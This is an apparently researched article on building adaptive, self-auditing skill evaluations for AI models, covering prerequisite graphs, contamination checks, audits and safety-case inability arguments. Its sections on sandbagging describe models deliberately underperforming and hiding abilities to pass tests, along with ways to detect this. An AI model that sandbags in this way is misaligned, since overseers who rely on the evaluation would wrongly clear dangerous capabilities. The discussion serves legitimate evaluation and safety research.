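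Person-fit is also a poor test of the prerequisite graph itself. Its predicted success rates come from other models' answers, so it detects models that differ from the rest. If most models can solve quadratic equations but fail linear ones, calibration will rate the linear items as harder, and a model with this pattern will fit well. Reversed pairs are more useful than person-fit when many models violate the same prerequisite.

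### What else can look like a violation

Even a reliable reversal doesn't prove that a model has mastered an advanced skill without its prerequisite. The evaluator can tell the main explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong graph | Use new items and more models | Many models still show the reversal |
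| Faulty item | Check the answer key and use other items on the same skill | The reversal disappears |
| Memorised answers | Write new advanced items | Success on the advanced skill falls |
| Alternative route | Take away the tool or method | Success falls on new and old advanced items alike |
| Formatting failure | Change the answer format | Success on the prerequisite rises |
| Deliberate underperformance | Change the incentives, or fine-tune the model on the task | Success on the prerequisite may rise |

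Chance and mismatched item difficulty can also produce apparent violations, so it makes sense to first repeat the test with more items of similar length.

An item may be faulty only in some settings. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, 21% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU were significantly easier or harder in Spanish than in English, after allowing for overall ability. In Swahili, the figure was 69%. A poor translation or a real weakness in the language could cause such a difference, so someone has to read the items to tell which. The fault may also be in the scoring. Costa cites evidence that the same answers can receive different scores when the evaluator replaces the language model that judges them. Rescoring the old answers with another judge is an easy check, because the tested model doesn't have to take the test again.

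In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested for memorised answers by comparing models' success on original benchmark items with their success on paraphrases. They tried this on models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The comparison flagged 62% to 75% of the models in each group trained on the original wording, and neither of two control models. It flagged none of the models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing the paraphrases with newly written items did reveal their memorisation.

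A drop on paraphrased items doesn't by itself show contamination, because the paraphrases may be harder. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the drop for a clean model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes other checks, such as searching the web for the question or asking the model to reconstruct a masked part of it.

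Xiao and Cheng also found that contamination hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, mainly because it affected them all about equally. That finding is less reassuring for skill profiles, because if every model has memorised the same advanced items, the ranking may be right even though every model receives credit for a skill it lacks.

An alternative route, such as the algebra program, also works on new problems. The model has the advanced skill as long as the route is available, so the evaluator should correct the graph rather than the profile.

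Formatting failures are easiest to find by reading the raw answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues told each model to reply with only one letter, and their program counted answers in any other format as failures. A small coding model got 9.6% of easy questions right and 13.7% of medium ones. Scores this low on multiple-choice questions may reflect formatting more than medical knowledge. A formatting failure should also appear in tests of unrelated skills that use the same format.

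Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method from neuropsychology, where examiners use multiple-choice tests to detect patients who exaggerate their problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 40 questions with four options each, random guessing would get three or fewer right only about 0.5% of the time.

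When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up by shuffling the options to test whether a model's preference stays with the position or moves with the content. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could match both the accuracy and the spread of answers expected from a model that doesn't know the material. Most agent tasks also lack a useful chance level, so a model that fails on purpose may look the same as one that can't do the task.

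### Inability and precursor arguments

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, wrongly concluding that a model lacks a capability could lead a developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. The risk is greatest when evaluators test the model on an easier task and infer from its failure that it can't do the harmful one.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of this inability argument. A red team lists possible strategies for causing harm with the system and designs proxy tasks. A model that fails these tasks is supposed to be unable to carry out the strategies. The developer then shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly divides a claim of inability into several capability limits and presents evidence that the system is below each one. In the terms of knowledge space theory, a proxy task is a prerequisite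 of the harmful task, and the argument is as reliable as that prerequisite.

A precursor argument also makes a prediction about future models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursory capabilities as smaller capabilities that a model needs before it can have more advanced ones. If the current model lacks a precursor, the next model supposedly won't have the dangerous capability yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that a single improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability at once, or that the gap between them could be shorter than the time between evaluations. A precursor argument therefore needs both a true prerequisite and a long enough gap. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on much simpler tasks, the expected order of learning did not hold in 29% of cases.

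Some developers' policies rely on similar reasoning. Google defines the critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. It treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk. To reduce the chance of wrongly concluding that a capability is absent, Google sets lower alert thresholds and tries to test models with suitable tools and computing power. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the case that an AI system will not commit serious sabotage can at first rest largely on the system's limited capabilities. Anthropic expects more evidence, such as monitoring, as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

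An inability argument holds only if every route to the harm requires the missing skill. A model that fails every test of finding flaws in software can't break into a network by finding a new flaw, but it might still persuade an employee to reveal a password. In a surmise system, persuasion would be another clause for the skill of breaking into a network. Google acknowledges the limits of such an analysis with the phrase "main foreseeable paths", since a model may find a path that nobody foresaw.

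A failure also has to reflect a real lack of ability before it can be used to rule out harder tasks. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Anyone who had inferred from the original result that the model couldn't do anything harder would have started from a false premise.

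Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a model without the skill would fail the proxy task 80% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate from 10% to about 0.7%. If violations of the prerequisite, poor elicitation and sandbagging together raise that 5% to 40%, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 5%. An easier proxy task could make the inference safer, because a dangerous model would be less likely to fail it, but the test would clear fewer harmless models because they would also pass more often.

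Inability arguments are hardest to defend when the dangerous skill is deception, because a model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities may also be able to deliberately fail the test meant to detect this. Developers also can't make these arguments once models become capable enough. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

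Precursor tasks are more useful for warning of a dangerous skill than for ruling it out. If a model passes a precursor task, the developer can test the dangerous skill directly or add safeguards, and occasional false alarms may be acceptable. This use requires only that the precursor usually appears before the dangerous skill. Clearing a model because it failed the task requires the prerequisite to hold for that particular model, and the evaluator can rarely be sure of this without also testing the dangerous skill.

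## Building an adaptive evaluation that detects its own errors

An adaptive test skips the questions that would expose a false prerequisite, so an evaluator who wants to catch such errors has to reserve part of the budget for asking some of them anyway. One workable design has seven steps:

1. Write down the claims that the profile has to support.
2. Decide how certain each claim must be, given the cost of getting it wrong.
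3. Keep only the prerequisite links that hold in data from recent models.
4. Divide the skills into small domains and test adaptively within each.
5. Test a random selection of the inferred skills directly.
6. Report tested and inferred skills separately, with the uncertainty of each.
7. Repeat the checks as models change.

Nobody appears to have tried the whole design on language models, but there is evidence about several of its parts.

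### Claims and the cost of errors

A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats every score as a claim about something nobody can observe directly. The claim should be specific enough to check, such as "without tools, the model solves at least 90% of newly written linear equations of up to three steps" rather than "the model can solve linear equations." For an agent, the claim should also name the scaffold (or harness). *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a study in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 30 percentage points.

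*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the consequences of using a score should determine how much evidence it needs. For a skill profile, this can be a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a skill, *M* the cost of a false mastery, *A* the cost of a false absence and *T* the cost of testing the skill directly. Reporting mastery without a test has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M*, and reporting absence has an expected cost of *pA*. If a direct test would settle the matter, the evaluator should therefore

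- report mastery without a test if *p* > 1 − *T*/*M*
- report absence without a test if *p* < *T*/*A*
- test the skill directly otherwise.

If a direct test costs $50 and either error costs $500, the cut-offs are 90% and 10%. ALEKS's cut-offs of 80% and 20% would suit an evaluator if either error cost five times as much as a test. Wrongly reporting a dangerous skill as absent might cost $50,000 or far more. At $50,000, the evaluator could report absence without a test only if *p* were below 0.1%.

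In the five-skill example, the adaptive test put the chance that a model couldn't add at 1 in 60,000, when in fact it couldn't. The graph can't justify a probability that extreme, so the evaluator should limit *p* according to how often the link has failed in other models. To show with 95% confidence that a link fails less than 0.1% of the time, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent models that all follow it. There are not that many, so the evaluator has to test the dangerous skill directly.

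### Links that hold in recent models

An expert or a curriculum can suggest prerequisite links, but Cui and colleagues found that strong models that solved an advanced question were hardly more likely than usual to have solved its prerequisites. The evaluator therefore needs to check each link using models that have taken items on both skills. If 59 independent models have the advanced skill and all of them also have the prerequisite, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the link fails for less than 5% of models with the advanced skill.

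A link can be reliable in one direction and unreliable in the other. Suppose 100 models have the following skills:

| | Can solve quadratic equations | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve linear equations | 78 | 12 |
| Cannot | 2 | 8 |

Of the 80 models that can solve quadratic equations, 2 can't solve linear ones, so inferring that a model can solve linear equations because it can solve quadratic ones would be wrong 2.5% of the time. But of the 10 models that can't solve linear equations, 2 can solve quadratic ones, so inferring that a model can't solve quadratic equations because it can't solve linear ones would be wrong 20% of the time. An evaluator using the cut-offs of 90% and 10% could skip linear equations after success on quadratic ones, but should still test quadratic equations after failure on linear ones.

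The adaptive test can do this automatically if the forbidden state starts with a probability of 2% instead of zero. Every combination of skills then needs a starting probability, which is one reason to keep domains small.

When many candidate links are tested, some will pass by luck, so the evaluator should choose links using one group of models and check them on another, preferably newer, group. Before dropping a link, the evaluator should also use new items to retest the models that appear to violate it.

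Testing only a few models can also make estimates of item properties unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from each model by recording which wrong option it chose, but this works only for multiple-choice items. *Model or Scaffold?* simulates answers from the fitted statistical model and checks whether the analysis recovers the values that produced them, which would work for any design. For a prerequisite graph, the simulation should include some AI models that violate the graph.

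### The price of dropping a link

Suppose we reject the link from linear to quadratic equations (*d* → *e*) in the five-skill example based on the data. Quadratic equations still require multiplication and addition, unless we reject those links too. The table shows how many questions a test needs if there are no slips or guesses and all states are equally likely.

| Links kept | States | Most questions needed | Average |
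|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All except *d* → *e* | 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
| None that lead to *e* | 12 | 4 | 3.7 |
| None | 32 | 5 | 5 |

Dropping the one link adds 0.4 questions on average, but a model that lacks only linear equations now gets a correct profile instead of the false one it got under the original graph. If settling one skill costs $50 and a false entry costs $500, dropping the link adds $20 per evaluation on average, which is worth paying when keeping the link would falsify more than 4% of profiles.

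The adaptive test gets longer as the evaluator drops more links, and with none left it is as long as a direct test of every skill. If the data support only a few links, the graph may not be worth using.

### Auditing the inferences

An audit tests some of the inferred skills directly. If one inferred skill in ten is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen ones include at least one error is

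1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which first reaches 90% at *n* = 22. If one in 20 is wrong, the evaluator needs 45, and if one in 100 is wrong, 230. These numbers are slightly too high for a short profile, because the audit doesn't pick the same skill twice. With 100 inferred skills, 10 of them wrong, 20 audits are enough.

Twenty-two audits are too few to estimate the profile's error rate precisely. If they find no errors, the rate could still be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level, and if they find one, it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%.

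The calculation also assumes that each audit determines whether the model has the skill, which a single item can't do. With a slip rate of 10% and one item per skill, a model that had mastered all 22 skills would still get at least one item wrong about 90% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs perhaps ten items for each audited skill, or 220 in all.

ALEKS avoids this burden by pooling many students' answers to its random check question, as Cosyn, Doble and colleagues did in *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space* (2013). Such data can also show where the system predicts poorly. Matayoshi and colleagues examined the 248 problem types that had served as the check question at least 300 times. They measured how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Values ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, and the researchers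 referred two problem types with unusually poor results to content experts. An AI evaluator could pool audits across models in the same way, but this would measure the method's average accuracy and couldn't show that its results for a particular model are accurate.

The evaluator has to audit randomly chosen skills because the test's most certain results can be wrong. For the model that couldn't add, an evaluator who audited the least certain skills first would reach addition last.

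The audit also has to cover skills both below and above the reported state. Auditing the skills below it, which the test inferred the model has, can reveal false masteries, while auditing those above it, which the test inferred the model lacks, can reveal false absences. One random sample from the whole profile may contain too few of either kind. Suppose a test infers that a model has 80 skills and lacks 20, and two of the 20 absences are false. A random sample of 22 from all 100 skills would include at least one of the false absences only 39% of the time. Sampling the two groups separately is better, and a group of 20 is small enough to test completely.

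The evaluator should calculate the error rate before using the audit answers to correct the profile, because calculating it afterward would make the method look more accurate than it is. After finding an error, the evaluator should test the other skills inferred through the same link. If the error rate exceeds a limit set in advance, the safest response is to test all the remaining inferred skills.

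### Balanced content and fresh items

An adaptive test can neglect parts of a subject. For example, it may favor a few engineering questions because they best separate strong models. Li and colleagues, who developed ATLAS, recommend explicit content balancing for this reason. The evaluator can set a minimum number of items for each domain, and vary the wording and format of items within each skill so that one formatting problem can't decide the result.

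Human testing programmes also limit how often they use each item, because test takers may pass it on. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (2026) simulates a programme with 1,000 items in five content categories, 500 test takers per cycle and an exposure limit of 30%. ATLAS kept item exposure below 12%, and its tests for different models overlapped by 11% to 23%.

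A percentage limit may not be enough for AI models. If an evaluator sends an item to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could train later models on that item, so even one use may expose it. It seems safer to count exposure separately for each developer and retire items after a few uses. Zheng and colleagues used a non-public bank of medical questions to reduce the risk of memorisation, but a private bank gradually loses this protection if the evaluator keeps reusing it.

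New items need difficulty estimates before an ability-scale test can use them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* describes a model that predicts an item's difficulty from its text, and a generator that writes items of a requested difficulty. The evaluator should treat the predicted difficulties as provisional until several models have answered the new items. For a knowledge-space test, someone also has to check that a new item requires the same skill as the old ones.

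### Recalibrating as models change

If an evaluator re-estimates every item whenever new models or benchmarks arrive, old and new ability scores may no longer be comparable. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues solve this by fixing the properties of a set of anchor items and estimating new items relative to them. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted scores on the full dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points across more than 400 models. Anchors spread over the whole range of item properties worked much better than those with the highest discrimination. On one of their two collections, results were unstable with 25 reference models, and about 100 were needed.

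*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that an anchor set may contain too few suitable items for a model that is stronger or weaker than all the reference models. Its method generates harder or easier items when this happens. Revising a benchmark can also stretch the scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, but the two comparisons in the audit had only six and seven.

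Anchors should stay fixed, but the evaluator should recheck prerequisite links on each new generation of models and after any major change in training. Keeping a link fixed preserves comparability with old profiles, but a new model may be the first to violate it. Shared collections of item-level results, such as the one in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), could supply some of the data if the same models answered items on both linked skills.

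*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) recommends recalibrating after material changes to an agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, and after sustained shifts in its answers to particular questions. It also recommends running the full benchmark periodically to measure the short version's error. For the agent in the study, calibrating on 14 runs from one day worked about as well as calibrating on four weeks of data, perhaps because the agent was changing little at the time.

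### Reporting the profile

A reader should be able to see which entries come from direct tests. For a hypothetical model, with a mastery threshold of 80%, the report might look like this:

| Skill | Result | Evidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Mastered | Inferred from linear equations; link failed in 4 of 200 models | Link fails 0.5% to 5% of the time |
| Multiplication | Mastered | Inferred, then audited: 9 of 10 right | Success rate 55% to 99.7% |
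| Fractions | Not mastered | Tested: 3 of 10 right | Success rate 7% to 65% |
| Linear equations | Mastered | Tested: 10 of 10 right | Success rate 69% to 100% |
| Quadratic equations | Uncertain | Tested: 7 of 10 right | Success rate 35% to 93% |

The intervals for ten items are wide, and three of them include the threshold. An evaluator who needs a firm claim about one of these skills should add items. The report should also give the audit's error rates for masteries and absences, and any signs that the model's answers don't fit the graph.

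### The missing validation study

The best test of the design would compare its profiles with profiles from complete testing. For example, researchers could write 40 items for each of 30 skills in three domains, using composite tasks so that the logical dependences were known. They would give all 1,200 items to 120 models from many developers, producing 144,000 answers. Short questions with automatic scoring would keep this affordable. The researchers would use the 80 older models to select links and set starting probabilities, then test the result on the 40 newest.

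Half the items for each skill would go into the adaptive test and half into the complete profile. If both used the same items, a faulty item could cause the same error in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. Two complete profiles based on different items would also differ sometimes, so the researchers should measure that difference and compare it with the difference between the adaptive test and the complete profile.

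With every answer recorded, they could replay any number of procedures at no further testing cost. At least four deserve comparison at the same budget:

- the adaptive test with prerequisite links and audits
- the same test without links, to isolate what the links contribute
- a random sample of items, with untested skills predicted from the model's overall accuracy and the usual difficulty of each skill
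- an ability-scale test, with mastery predicted from the model's ability.

The study would report each procedure's rates of false mastery and false absence and the total resources it used, including for audits. It should also include a few models trained to lack a known prerequisite, to test whether the audits detect the gap.

Existing studies cover parts of this plan. Zheng and colleagues compared an adaptive test with the full question bank, but only for a single ability. A cheap pilot could reuse the mathematics answers from Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, though it would need a prerequisite graph and newer models. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare the Performance of Two Adaptive Assessment Engines* (Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn, 2022) tested a new version of the ALEKS assessment against the old one. A study of AI models could give both tests to every model instead of randomising.

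Random sampling can be more accurate than adaptive testing. She and Lin compared methods of estimating an agent's score on 519 questions and tested them on 287 later runs. With 50 questions, adaptive testing on a single ability scale had an average error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for random sampling. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.4 for adaptive testing and 1.8 for random sampling, and an adaptive version with several abilities reached 1.0. They still deployed a fixed set of questions spread over the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to run and allowed question-by-question comparisons.

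Other results also favour simple methods when calibration data is scarce. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 32 computer-use tasks using data from nine agents, and selection inspired by item response theory had an error of 8.1 points, compared with 5.9 for random selection. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random subsets of TruthfulQA had an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 9.7 for the better of two versions of a learned method. All these studies predict total scores, so they don't show which method would produce the best skill profile. She and Lin also point out that they did not measure missed regressions or wrong release decisions, which a validation study of profiles should measure.

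### When to test every skill

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the number of skills in the profile, so auditing cancels most of the saving when the profile is short. Suppose the adaptive test settles 30% of skills directly and the evaluator audits 22 inferred masteries and 22 inferred absences. The evaluator then tests 74 skills in a profile of 100, a saving of 26%, and 194 in a profile of 500, a saving of 61%. In a profile of 50, only 35 skills would be inferred, fewer than the 44 planned audits, so the evaluator might as well test everything.

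Direct testing is also better when items take little effort to run, because building and maintaining a graph can take more effort than it saves. It is also better when few comparable models exist, such as for the first model trained in a new way, or when the skills have few real prerequisites. An evaluator can also combine the approaches by testing every dangerous skill directly and using audited inferences for the rest.
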